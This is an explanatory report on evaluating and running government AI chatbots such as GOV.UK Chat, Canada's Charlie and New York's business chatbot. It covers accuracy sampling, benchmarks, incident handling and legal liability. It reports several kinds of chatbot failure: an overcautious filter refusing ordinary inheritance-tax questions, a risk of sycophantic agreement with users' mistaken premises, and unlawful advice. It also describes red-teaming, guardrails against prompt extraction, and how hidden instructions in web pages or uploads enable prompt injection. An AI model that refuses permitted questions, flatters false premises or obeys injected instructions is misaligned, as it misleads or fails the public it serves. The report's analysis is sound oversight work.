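Accuracy and answer rate should be considered together, because a chatbot that declines every difficult question can be very accurate but nearly useless. At GOV.UK Chat's published rates, about 79% of in-scope questions (0.88 × 0.90) get an answer that meets the full standard, about 9% get one that doesn't, and 12% get no answer.

Pressure to raise the answer rate can make the service worse, because the questions the chatbot now declines are probably harder. If the team raised the rate from 88% to 95% and only 60% of the extra answers were accurate, the share of people who got a right answer would rise from 79% to 83%, but the share who got a deficient one would also rise, from about 9% to nearly 12%.

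Whether that is a good trade depends on the subject. If a refusal costs the user a £10 phone call and a wrong deadline costs £1,500, the chatbot should decline whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 10 ÷ 1,500, or about 0.7%. If a mistake would cost only £2, less than the call, it should always answer. A single target for every topic therefore makes little sense.

Testers need questions the chatbot should answer and questions it should decline, and they should count how often it declines the first kind or answers the second. The second group should include requests for personal advice, questions that belong to a local council, and questions that sound official but have no answer on GOV.UK. When the chatbot declines a question, it should also tell the person where to go next.

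During the web pilot, some people got no answer because GOV.UK Chat couldn't respond with confidence to the way they phrased their questions. The team then let the chatbot ask a clarifying question when a user's question was ambiguous. To test this, a tester can write two versions of each question, one of which leaves out a vital detail. The chatbot should ask for the missing detail but answer the complete version directly. The tester also needs a scripted reply to the clarifying question, because a chatbot may ask a good question and then ignore the reply.

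### Trying to break it

Red-teaming of GOV.UK Chat in July 2024 exposed problems that the team didn't believe it could solve by rewording the model's instructions, so the team added a separate check on each answer, according to the Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024). The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describes the current version, which uses another LLM call to look for personal information, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. A different check on the user's question looks for attempts to trick the system or reveal its hidden instructions.

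These checks take time, and GOV.UK Chat takes 10.7 seconds on average to answer. The team says users found this acceptable, though satisfaction rose when the team simulated faster answers. Showing the first sentences while the model writes the rest would shorten the wait, but people would then read part of an answer before all of it had been checked for safety. The team would have to redesign some of its safeguards first.

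In the two pilots, users made 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into a harmful or inappropriate response, and the Government Digital Service reports that its safeguards stopped all of them. By the 3/n rule, the true success rate of such attempts could still be as high as about 0.6%. The attempts made up about 2% of all questions. At the same rate, a million questions a year would include some 19,000 attempts, and more than 100 would get through if 0.6% succeeded.

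The limit applies only to users' casual attempts, not to the skilled attacks that red-teamers, including the AI Security Institute, try. The count of 508 may also omit the most important attempts, because it wouldn't include an attack that got past the safeguards unnoticed.

A red team for a public service should also imitate honest people who are mistaken. Someone might write, "My neighbour said I have until March to claim, so I'm fine, aren't I?" A chatbot that tends to agree with users may confirm the wrong date, and safeguards against abuse won't catch the error.

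### Pass marks and a staged release

Testers should set the pass marks before they see any results. Otherwise a team that expected 95% and got 90% will find reasons to accept 90%. The Government Digital Service's summary of the pilots mentions no score the chatbot had to reach before its wider release.

For ordinary topics, the pass mark can be a percentage that takes the margin of error into account. A department might require the low end of the margin to be above 85%, so a score of 90% would pass if it came from 1,000 answers but not from 50. For serious mistakes, a count works better. Finding no wrong deadlines in 600 questions would suggest a true error rate below about 0.5%. If that is still too high, the department needs a longer test, or should make the chatbot decline questions about deadlines and give a phone number.

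When the builders change the model, they should run the old and new versions on the same questions and compare the answers. Suppose the new version fixes 40 of 1,000 answers and breaks 15. The score rises by 2.5 points, but somebody should read the 15 broken answers before the switch. If three of them concern benefit deadlines, the service may be worse despite the higher score. GOV.UK Chat has already gone through a large model change. It first ran on the technology behind ChatGPT (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*) and later moved to Claude.

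GOV.UK Chat reached the public in stages. The figures for the soft launch, when the government released the chatbot without publicity, come from the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), and the number of registered users comes from Trendall.

| Stage | People | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Web pilot | 10,136 | 23,838 |
| App pilot, over four weeks | 641 | 2,670 |
| Soft launch, from 26 March 2026 | More than 7,800 | More than 15,000 |
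| Official launch, 14 May 2026 | Open to 563,000 registered app users | |

The soft launch was a good idea because it let the team watch ordinary people use the chatbot for seven weeks before ministers drew attention to it. The team reported the same performance as in the app pilot. People also had to opt in, which kept early numbers down. But the app pilot used Apple's system for testing apps, so everyone in it had an iPhone and was willing to try unfinished software. A person with an old phone and poor English may get worse answers, and a pilot like this would be unlikely to show it.

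Reviewers can miss a rare mistake even in a large pilot. If one answer in 2,000 wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify for a payment, reviewers who read 1,338 random answers have about a 51% chance of seeing no such answer. At that rate, the soft launch probably produced seven or eight of these mistakes, but reviewers would have to read every answer to be sure of finding them. Reviewers will find more if they concentrate on conversations about eligibility and deadlines.

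Each stage of testing should have a rule for stopping, such as one confirmed wrong deadline that the team can't explain, and a named person who can apply it. The number of poor answers can grow quickly as more people use the chatbot. According to the department responsible for GOV.UK Chat, some government call centres take about 100,000 calls a day, and the chatbot could deal with up to half of the queries. If it handled 50,000 questions a day at its published rates, about 4,400 answers a day would fall short.

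### What people get from general chatbots

Many people already ask ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini questions about government. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on British public services. Its test set, CitizenQuery-UK, has 22,066 questions and expected answers drawn from 2,781 pages of GOV.UK.

A language model wrote both the questions and the expected answers, for invented people of different ages, incomes, levels of education and parts of the UK. Because models tend to write stiff, tidy questions, the researchers used posts from Reddit and other forums to make them sound more natural. Three people then checked a sample of 100 question-and-answer pairs twice. The researchers generated nine pairs for each page, so the mix of questions reflects how GOV.UK is divided into pages rather than what people ask most.

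To score an answer, another model splits it into claims and checks each against the facts in the expected answer. Precision (P) is the share of claims that those facts support. Recall (R) is the number of supported claims divided by the number of expected facts, capped at 1. The final score is 2PR ÷ (P + R), so a perfect answer scores 1. The table shows five of the eleven models, tested without being shown sample answers.

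| Model | Mean score | Median score | Declined to answer | Extra claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.0% | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.8% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

The medians are higher than the means because most answers were good and a minority were very bad. ChatGPT 5.2 had one of the highest medians but a lower mean than Claude 4.5 Haiku, whose scores varied less. The more consistent model might well be the better choice for a public service.

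The Open Data Institute, the British research body that created the benchmark, gives examples of the bad answers. Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland. It also gave a small charity the standard tax deadline without asking about its legal form, which determines what return it must file and when. Another model said that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate required a court order, which could have led a parent to consult a lawyer unnecessarily.

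The most worrying result is that the models almost never declined to answer. Asking them to be brief didn't solve the problem either. When Majithia and colleagues gave them three sample answers to imitate, six of the eleven models gave shorter answers, and five of those six scored lower. A department that wants short answers should test the short-answer version of its chatbot separately.

The scores are probably too high. If an expected answer contained 12 facts, a typical Claude answer would make nearly 29 claims. It could score 0.92 only if the judge found support for about 25 of them, twice the number of facts. The judge was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which was also one of the models tested. The spread between good and bad answers is more informative than the exact scores.

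CitizenQuery-UK also tested the models without web search, which everyday chatbots often use, and several of the models are now old. An American test from autumn 2026 is closer to ordinary use. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) that the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting logistics before the midterm elections. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

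Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the non-profit said it got comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers. GOV.UK Chat also runs on Claude, so comparing the two tests suggests how much a service depends on the documents, instructions and checks around the model, although the tests asked about different countries and used different standards.

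Other American tests also found these chatbots unreliable on elections, but to different degrees. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' election answers. Forum AI's questions were part of a wider test on news and politics, so the difference from 14% may be due as much to the questions as to the chatbots. The States United Democracy Center found that ChatGPT and Google's AI sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

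General chatbots can also change during a test. Around 2 February 2026, during testing for the States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*, Google's AI stopped writing summaries for some questions and gave only lists of links. A department that compares its own chatbot with a commercial one should therefore test both on the same day and record the date.

### Is it enough to beat the alternatives?

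When an official chatbot tests badly, its supporters often reply that it need only be better than what people use now. This argument has some merit, because a government that waits for a perfect chatbot leaves people with phone queues and general chatbots that usually answer even when they lack the information. The Government Digital Service says GOV.UK Chat scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, but its summary gives no figures for those assistants.

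The published results can't be compared directly because the tests mark answers differently. An answer with nine of ten expected facts and no false ones would score about 0.95 in CitizenQuery-UK, but GOV.UK Chat's assessors could fail it as incomplete. ChatGPT's one in ten on voting questions is an American figure that counts wrong or outdated answers, while GOV.UK Chat's 10% counts incomplete ones. A fair comparison would put the same questions to both chatbots and have the same people mark the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them.

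Without an official chatbot, some people would ask a general chatbot, but others would read the guidance or phone. Suppose that, of 1,000 users, 300 would ask a general chatbot, 500 would read the guidance and 200 would phone. If these routes mislead 14%, 5% and 4% of people, 75 people end up with a wrong answer. An official chatbot that misled 10% would mislead 100, so it would be more accurate than the general chatbots but still leave the public worse informed. Only the 14% comes from a real test, and some users would otherwise have given up without asking anyone, so a real comparison might favour the official chatbot. A department can't know until it has measured the other routes too.

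Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told The Times that GOV.UK Chat was "much more accurate than the human context", according to Bearing & Course Advisory's *AI is exposing the organisation*. The consultancy objects that an official on the phone can look at a person's records, notice an exception or pass the case to a specialist, so a comparison should cover more than answers. The objection is fair, although phone staff also make mistakes and some callers never get through. Testers could give 200 volunteers a realistic problem each, send half to the chatbot and half to the helpline, and count how many in each group take the right step.

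Trust in an official chatbot could make its mistakes more harmful than ChatGPT's, even at the same error rate. In the first experiment, some users dismissed the risk of error because of the GOV.UK name, as UKAuthority's *GDS reports progress on GenAI chatbot for GOV.UK* also reported. People may double-check a date from ChatGPT but act at once on the same date from the government.

Doing better than the alternatives is a reasonable minimum for GOV.UK Chat on questions about driving tests or setting up a company. For benefit deadlines and eligibility, the department should also set a limit on serious mistakes that doesn't depend on how other chatbots perform. If GOV.UK Chat can't meet that limit on a topic, it can still show the right page and phone number, as the website did before.

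## Finding and repairing failures once a chatbot is in use

A chatbot that passes its tests in March can give wrong answers in April, when tax rates and benefit limits change. The public will also ask questions that no tester thought of. Somebody therefore has to keep looking for mistakes after launch. In the best-known cases so far, outsiders found them first.

### What outsiders found

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which speaks for British taxpayers who can't afford an adviser, asked GOV.UK Chat several common tax questions in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the answers. One good answer concerned a person with £5,000 of bank interest. The chatbot gave the correct £10,000 threshold for registering to file a return and mentioned that other factors might still require the person to file.

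Another answer was wrong. LITRG asked whether someone who gives a house to their sister owes capital gains tax, and the chatbot answered that no tax would arise. British tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. If the owner bought a second home for £150,000 and it is worth £250,000 on the day of the gift, they may owe tax on the £100,000 gain, even though they received nothing.

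The third answer was right only for some people. A pensioner with a pension of £33,000 asked whether they had to pay back a winter heating payment, and the chatbot began with "No". The charge applies when total taxable income is above £35,000, so someone with the same pension and £3,000 in rental income would have to pay. The chatbot then suggested checking the threshold, but a reader who stopped at the first line would have missed that.

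LITRG found the chatbot less accurate on tax than the 90% that the Government Digital Service reports for all topics. LITRG gave no accuracy figure and said its sample was much smaller, so its test shows some of the ways tax answers go wrong but not how often.

Ruby Flanagan of Which?, a British consumer organisation, found similar gaps. When she asked about tax on rental income, the answer gave the main thresholds and the registration deadline but didn't mention that a landlord must choose between a £1,000 allowance and deducting actual expenses. A landlord with £6,000 of rent and £3,000 of expenses who deducted both the allowance and the expenses would declare £2,000 of profit instead of £3,000.

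In Canada, auditors put six tax questions to Charlie, the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, and to other publicly available AI tools. Charlie answered two correctly and the other tools answered five, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025). With only six questions, two correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 4% to 78%, so the result is consistent with the agency's own tests, in which Charlie had met a 70% threshold. But the auditors did find a specific fault. Auditor General Karen Hogan told MPs that Charlie contained only general information on personal income tax and therefore struggled with business questions (openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts*).

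In the auditors' test calls, the agency's telephone staff accurately answered only 17% of general questions about individual taxes. Hogan remarked that Charlie, at 33%, was a little more accurate. The comparison is loose because only two of Charlie's six questions were about individual taxes.

New York City's chatbot, launched in autumn 2023 to help business owners follow local rules, gave the most alarming advice. In 2024 reporters found it telling employers that they could take some of their workers' tips, and suggesting that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city added warnings, improved some answers and seemed to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer. The city took it down in early February 2026, after a new mayor, Zohran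 Mamdani, had called it "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible savings.

The newest case is America.gov, which the US government launched on 29 September 2026. Céline Gounder, a doctor, asked it 37 health questions, on subjects including autism and vaccines, and found both right and wrong answers (*I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*).

### Finding the cause

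Each of these failures needs a different repair, so the first step is to find where the answer went wrong. The table lists the five most common causes.

| Cause | How it shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The source text is wrong | The answer matches the official page, but the page contradicts the rules | Correct the page and update the chatbot's copy of it |
| The search found the wrong page | The links lead to a related subject, an old year or another part of the country | Remove or relabel the misleading page, or adjust the ranking |
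| The answer omits a condition | The retrieved page contains an exception that the answer lacks | Move the exception next to the rule on the page; add it to the expected answer |
| The chatbot didn't ask about the user's circumstances | A flat yes or no, although the rule depends on facts the user hasn't given | List the facts each topic needs, and have the chatbot ask for them |
| The safety filter is too strict | Refusals cluster on an ordinary subject, and rewording doesn't help | Narrow the filter and retest it with legitimate questions |

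The heating answer belongs in the fourth row, because the chatbot could have asked about other income. The landlord answer probably belongs in the second or third row. That answer also left out new digital reporting rules for landlords and self-employed people earning over £50,000, but the chatbot explained the rules in detail when Flanagan asked about them directly. The information was therefore in its sources, and the chatbot had either not retrieved the page or not used it.

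The answer about the sister's house is harder to classify from outside. The search may have found a page on gifts between husband and wife, which are usually free of the tax, or the model may have failed to apply a condition stated on the correct page. The team can tell which happened only from the log, which should record the question, the retrieved passages, the model's first draft, any decision by a filter, and the versions of the model and instructions in use. Without the passages, a team can spend weeks rewording its instructions when the problem is an old web page.

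Flanagan also ran into what looks like an overcautious filter. She asked how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate, and the chatbot twice refused to answer. On the third attempt, it replied that its response didn't meet the content guidelines, perhaps because it might be misleading or amount to professional advice. Rephrasing the question didn't help. It is reasonable to bar the chatbot from giving personal tax advice, but the main exemptions from inheritance tax are public information. A better reply would explain them, decline to recommend one, and link to the official page.

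Charlie's problem was close to the second cause, except that there was no right page to find. The Canada Revenue Agency has since moved to a generative chatbot and planned to expand its sources from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000 by early November 2025, according to its *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025). That should help with business questions, but it also triples the number of pages the search could mix up, so the agency needs to retest the personal tax questions that worked before.

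Sometimes the right page exists but the chatbot can't use it. GOV.UK Chat draws on general guidance and leaves out HMRC's detailed manuals, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). If only a manual covers a case, changing the search won't produce a complete answer. HMRC can add a plain version of the material to the general guidance, which would also help people who never use the chatbot.

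After any repair, the team should ask the original question again, along with several variations to check that the repair works for more than the original case. For the question about the house, these could include a gift to a brother, a gift of a flat, and a sale to a sister at half price.

### How many conversations to read each week

Most users will never report a wrong answer, because they don't know it is wrong. Reviewers therefore need to read a random sample of real conversations.

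Suppose a chatbot's accuracy is normally 90% and the department wants to notice if it falls to 85%. If reviewers read too few conversations, they can't distinguish a real fall from an unlucky week. The standard formula for the number needed is:

> n = [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the normal accuracy, 0.90, and p₁ is the lower one, 0.85. The value of z₁ sets how often the department will accept a false alarm, and z₂ sets how reliably it wants to notice a real fall. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing, they are 1.645 and 0.84:

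> n = (1.645 × 0.300 + 0.84 × 0.357)² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 252

Scoring one answer from each of about 250 conversations a week is usually enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%. A simple rule would be to raise an alarm when 33 or more of the 250 answers fail. If accuracy stays at 90%, this rule would produce a false alarm in about 6% of weeks, or about three times a year. If accuracy drops to 85%, it would detect the drop in the first week about 81% of the time, and within two weeks about 96% of the time.

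The sample size needed hardly depends on how busy the chatbot is, so a service with 5,000 conversations a week needs about as large a sample as one with 500,000. After the Canadian agency upgraded its chatbot, it said that tests before release had shown about 90% accuracy but that it couldn't confirm accuracy in real use without reviewing every interaction (iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025)). The agency was mistaken, because reviewing a sample is enough. Another part of the same government did this in trials of AI Answers, a chatbot for federal websites. Experts evaluated 30% of the 7,851 questions, and accuracy rose from 94% in the first trial to 96.7% in the third, according to the Government of Canada (2025).

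Reading 250 conversations at 15 minutes each takes about 63 hours, nearly a week's work for two full-time reviewers. The Canadian agency spends much longer reviewing its telephone calls, at roughly an hour per call. In 2024–25 it reported spending more than 130,000 hours on about 132,000 calls.

Those call reviews also missed problems. The agency's reviewers had rated every business tax call in one sample accurate and complete, but the auditors checked the same calls and found 90% accurate and only 50% complete. The 130,000 hours of reviewing also led to only 2,200 hours of coaching, feedback or training. A department can avoid inflated ratings by having an outside expert rescore about 20 of the weekly conversations. To make sure the reviews lead to improvements, it needs a manager who must report what the team changed as a result of each week's sample.

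A five-point fall in total accuracy may come entirely from one subject. If a chatbot is 90% accurate on every subject, and accuracy on benefits, which account for a tenth of questions, drops to 40%, total accuracy falls to 85%. Reviewers should therefore break failures down by subject before deciding how serious a fall is.

A random sample easily misses rare mistakes, so the department should draw a second sample from conversations about eligibility and deadlines. It should keep the results of this second sample out of the weekly accuracy figure.

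### Reading logs without exposing people

Reviewers of real conversations will come across personal information. According to Which?, GOV.UK Chat stops details such as phone numbers and bank accounts from entering its logs, but salaries can get through. Health problems and family disputes are harder for software to recognise than account numbers. Someone who mentions a small village and a rare illness may be identifiable without giving their name.

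The department can reduce the risk by letting only a few trained people read a sample, removing personal details before anyone else sees it, and deleting the reviewers' copies after scoring. Users should also know that a person may read what they type.

GOV.UK Chat keeps its data separate from the identities people use to sign in. This protects users but makes it hard to contact someone after reviewers discover that the chatbot misled them. The department could attach a correction to the wrong answer in the user's chat history, which lasts 90 days, and show an alert when the person next opens the app, without finding out who they are. This would miss anyone who had deleted the app, but it would reach far more people than fixing the chatbot without telling users.

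### Retesting after a change

The tests need to be rerun when the model changes and when official guidance changes. Guidance changes are more frequent and easier to miss, so each test question should list the official pages its answer depends on. When an editor changes one of those pages, the system can rerun the affected questions automatically, and a specialist can update the expected answers before the new rules take effect. For example, Britain's tax year starts on 6 April, so specialists should finish this work in March.

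Changes to a chatbot's instructions also need to be recorded. Within a day or so of its launch, America.gov stopped answering some political questions, including questions about the 2020 presidential election. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) mentions speculation that the administration had interfered. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 September some users were still getting answers while others got refusals.

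The government may have decided that a service about benefits and fees shouldn't discuss past elections. That would be a defensible rule, though it looks bad if introduced just after the chatbot has contradicted the president. A public log of changes, with a date and a reason for each, would let people distinguish a general rule from a political intervention. The log could leave out details that would help an attacker.

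### Complaints and incident reports

GOV.UK Chat users can send feedback from a menu beside the text box. This is useful for reporting a wrong link, but someone who has lost money needs a reply, and often help from a different organisation. The Government Digital Service can repair the chatbot, but HMRC decides whether to cancel a penalty, so a single complaint form should reach both.

Specialists outside government can recognise wrong answers, which makes their complaints valuable. HMRC meets some of them regularly to discuss its guidance. On 27 May 2026, less than two weeks after the official launch of GOV.UK Chat, members reported that the chatbot gave a definitive reply before adding the context, a problem much like the one in the heating answer. HMRC agreed to investigate and to return to the subject in September, according to its *Guidance Strategy Forum notes* (2026). The next meeting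 was 16 weeks away, and a chatbot can repeat the same mistake thousands of times in that period. A report like this should go to the chatbot team the same day, and the person who made it should get a reply.

Canada also has an independent Taxpayers' Ombudsperson, who reviews complaints about the revenue agency's service. In June 2026 the ombudsperson's office announced seven recommendations for improvement (Office of the Taxpayers' Ombudsperson's *Taxpayers' Ombudsperson's 2025–2026 annual report highlights surge in complaints* (2026)). In New York, a city law requires a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess the tools that agencies use and set up a process for public complaints and corrective action. The law set a deadline of June 2026 and the city budgeted US$1.4 million for six staff, but in July there was no sign of the office (City & State's *Mamdani's government has started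 to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026)).

When a complaint or a sample reveals a serious mistake, somebody should write an incident report covering what the chatbot told people, when the fault began, how many similar answers are in the logs, and what the department will do for those affected. Searching the logs matters most, because a single complaint may come from one of 400 people who got the same answer.

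Telling people that they were given wrong information is easy to neglect. In Canada, the auditors found that a reviewer had identified wrong information in a recorded call, but nobody had told the caller, the only person the mistake could harm.

### When to switch it off

New York kept its chatbot running for almost two years after the first reports that it gave unlawful advice. Eric Adams, the mayor at the time, promised to fix the problems and build the best chatbot system in the world. Such a promise is hard to disprove because a team can always point to some answers that have improved.

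A department can avoid this by deciding before launch what would make it stop the chatbot. A benefits chatbot could start with thresholds like these, which are invented.

| What happens | What the department does | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| 33 or more of the weekly 250 answers fall short | Reviews another 250 | Two working days |
| The second sample is as bad | Returns to the last version that passed, or closes the service | Same day |
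| Reviewers confirm a wrong answer on eligibility or a deadline | Blocks that subject and gives a phone number | Same day |
| One user sees another's personal details | Closes the whole service | At once |

The second sample makes the team less likely to react to a random dip. If accuracy is still 90%, the chance that both samples cross the threshold is less than 0.5%. Returning to an older version works when a new model or instruction caused the fall in accuracy, but not when the official guidance is wrong, so the team needs to find the cause quickly.

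Blocking only the affected subject will often be enough. A chatbot that gives faulty answers about carers' benefits can still explain driving tests. The official who can block a subject should be on call at weekends and shouldn't need a minister's permission.

Closing a chatbot costs little compared with the larger programme it may belong to. New York's chatbot cost nearly US$600,000 to build, while the city had spent US$100 million on MyCity, the online services project that included it. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found that the city had managed the project and its contracts poorly. Officials who have promoted a project of that size may be reluctant to admit that its best-known part doesn't work, so it helps if they agree on a threshold for closing the chatbot while they still expect it to succeed.

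When the city finally closed the chatbot, it posted a notice that the "beta test has ended" and directed visitors to the main website. An employer who had taken a share of workers' tips on the chatbot's advice would not have learned from the notice that the advice was wrong. A better notice would list the subjects the chatbot got wrong and where to get help.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

A private company can be liable for what its chatbot tells a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a traveller whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that a customer could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

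Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and found the airline negligent. It saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is sensible, and it shows that linking to the right page doesn't automatically protect a company.

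The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) quotes New York's small business commissioner, Kevin Kim, who mentioned the Air Canada case while discussing the city's chatbot: "That can't happen to government." He meant that the city must not lose people's trust. Taken literally, his words are also close to the legal position, because people who rely on wrong official advice often have much weaker rights than an airline's customers.

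In Canada, tax lawyer David Rotfleisch told the Canadian Press, in a report carried by CJME, that people who file a wrong return after bad advice from the revenue agency's call centre have "no recourse" for the tax itself. They can ask for relief from interest or fees. In Britain, Which? explains that wrong advice may bind HMRC only if the taxpayer could reasonably rely on it and enforcing the law would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. HMRC considers whether the advice was clear and unconditional, influenced what the person did, and left them worse off. Which? thinks a chatbot user is unlikely to meet this test because the app repeatedly tells people to check its answers and gives them links.

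American law can be harsher. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired navy welder asked how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. Officials gave him an outdated limit, and he lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court held that wrong advice couldn't entitle him to money that Congress had not authorised. A chatbot that relies on an outdated web page could make the same mistake.

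These rules exist for a serious reason. If an official's error could entitle someone to money, a careless or dishonest employee could in effect change the law at other taxpayers' expense. But that argument is weaker when a government has built a chatbot to give everyone the same answer and encouraged people to use it instead of phoning.

How much a person loses from a wrong answer depends on the subject. The tax on the sister's house was due whatever the chatbot said, so the main harm to the owner is having to pay penalties and interest and missing the chance to decide against the gift. Someone wrongly told not to claim a benefit can lose the benefit itself. Waiving penalties would more or less make up for the owner's loss, but it wouldn't help the person who missed the benefit.

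Australia has a discretionary scheme that can compensate people for defective administration, and Britain's parliamentary ombudsman can recommend a payment. Using either takes time and effort, and neither gives people a right to the money.

A department could instead promise in advance to make up for losses caused by its chatbot's wrong answers. It could waive penalties for anyone who relied on an answer in good faith, and treat a late benefit claim as if it had arrived on the day of the conversation. If a chatbot answered a million questions a year and one answer in 2,000 cost somebody £1,500, full compensation would come to £750,000, or 75p a question. These figures are invented, but if a phone call costs the department £10, the savings from fewer calls would probably cover the compensation. Some of these payments would need legislation.

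People will also need proof of what the chatbot said. LITRG advises users to take screenshots, which is good advice because the government keeps GOV.UK Chat's logs for only 12 months. If someone asked in May 2026 about tax on income they were about to earn, their return for that tax year would be due by 31 January 2028, 20 months later. Keeping every conversation for longer would create a privacy risk for all users. A button that saves a dated copy of an answer would solve the problem for those who want one.

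### What a disclaimer can do

GOV.UK Chat is labelled "experimental" and, according to *About GOV.UK Chat*, comes with a warning to double-check its answers. Such warnings are honest and probably make some people more careful, but they can also weaken a later claim that it was reasonable to rely on an answer.

Disclaimers don't make a chatbot's answers correct, and they are least useful to the people who most need the chatbot. LITRG notes that the GOV.UK chatbot may help people who find the site difficult or overwhelming. But people who can't follow the site's guidance can't easily use it to check the chatbot's answers. New York made visitors accept its chatbot's limitations before using it, but the city's mayor later called it unusable.

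A specific warning works better than a general one. "This depends on your total income, including rent and savings" tells the pensioner what to check, and it should come before the word "No". "AI can make mistakes" appears with every answer, so people soon stop noticing it. Once a department knows that answers about gifts of property are unreliable, it should fix or block them rather than rely on a disclaimer.

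### Hidden instructions and dependence on a supplier

Attackers cause some failures deliberately. An LLM receives its instructions and its source documents as text and can't always tell them apart, so an attacker may hide an instruction in a web page, an email or an uploaded document in the hope that the model will follow it. A chatbot that reads only official pages is harder to attack this way than one that searches the whole web. The risk grows if the chatbot also reads public comments or documents that users upload.

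Filters catch some of these attacks, but limiting access is more dependable, as it is for agents. If an agent asks a person to confirm an action, the request should appear on a screen that the model can't alter. The department should also control who can edit the source pages and watch for unexpected changes to them.

Dependence on one supplier is a slower problem. Anthropic, the only supplier of GOV.UK Chat's model, could raise its price, withdraw the model or have an outage. Britain announced a partnership with Meta on AI assistants for public services in January 2026, alongside one with Anthropic (Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*), but GOV.UK Chat can't necessarily switch to Meta's model immediately.

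Legum (2026) reports in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that America.gov's developers had help from both Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. Canada designed AI Answers not to depend on a particular model, although the trial system ran only on GPT-4.1. This design makes switching models easier, but retesting is still necessary. A department could run its test questions on a second supplier's model every three months, so that it knows roughly how much worse the service would be after an emergency switch.

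The Canadian revenue agency's telephone system shows how expensive dependence on a supplier can become. The government signed a ten-year, C$50 million contract with IBM in 2015. After 18 amendments, its value had reached C$190 million by June 2025. Neither the revenue agency nor Shared Services Canada, which manages the contract, could confirm that the charges matched actual use. Chatbot contracts that charge by the question also require someone to track how many are asked.

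### Keeping the telephone

GOV.UK Chat is available only in the GOV.UK app, so users need a suitable phone, an email address and a One Login account. It doesn't offer translation because the government can't yet guarantee that translated answers are accurate. That caution is understandable, but it excludes people who read little English. The app doesn't require users to prove their identity, which helps those without a passport or driving licence.

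Others could use a chatbot but would rather speak to someone. Hogan told Canadian MPs that, for this reason, the revenue agency has to improve both self-service and its telephone lines. In one recording her auditors heard, a 90-year-old caller had spent nine minutes struggling to answer questions to prove their identity, and a chatbot with the same login rules would have been no easier to use.

The Canadian figures also show how quickly a telephone service can decline. Between March 2024 and March 2025 the number of staff answering calls fell by 22%, while the agency received 30% more calls over the year. The share of calls that staff answered within 15 minutes fell from 49% to 18%. The agency sent 8.6 million calls to automated services without offering callers the option of speaking to a person. A chatbot didn't cause this decline, but a government that cuts telephone staff because it expects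 a chatbot to take over could get the same result.

The cyberattack in November 2026 on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and pensions to millions of people, shows why that would be dangerous. The DWP detected the incident on the night of Thursday 26 November and took online services down as a precaution, according to Pylas (2026) in *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*. It had found no evidence that personal details were compromised. The DWP's *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* (2026) confirmed the next morning that regular payments were continuing.

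People who needed to make a claim or report a change, however, could not use the online services for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, or for pensions and disability benefits. The Universal Credit site returned after six days, but services for pensions and the Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit, were still offline (AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026)). Peters (2026) reported in *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* that claimants were still being told on 3 December that access might be intermittent.

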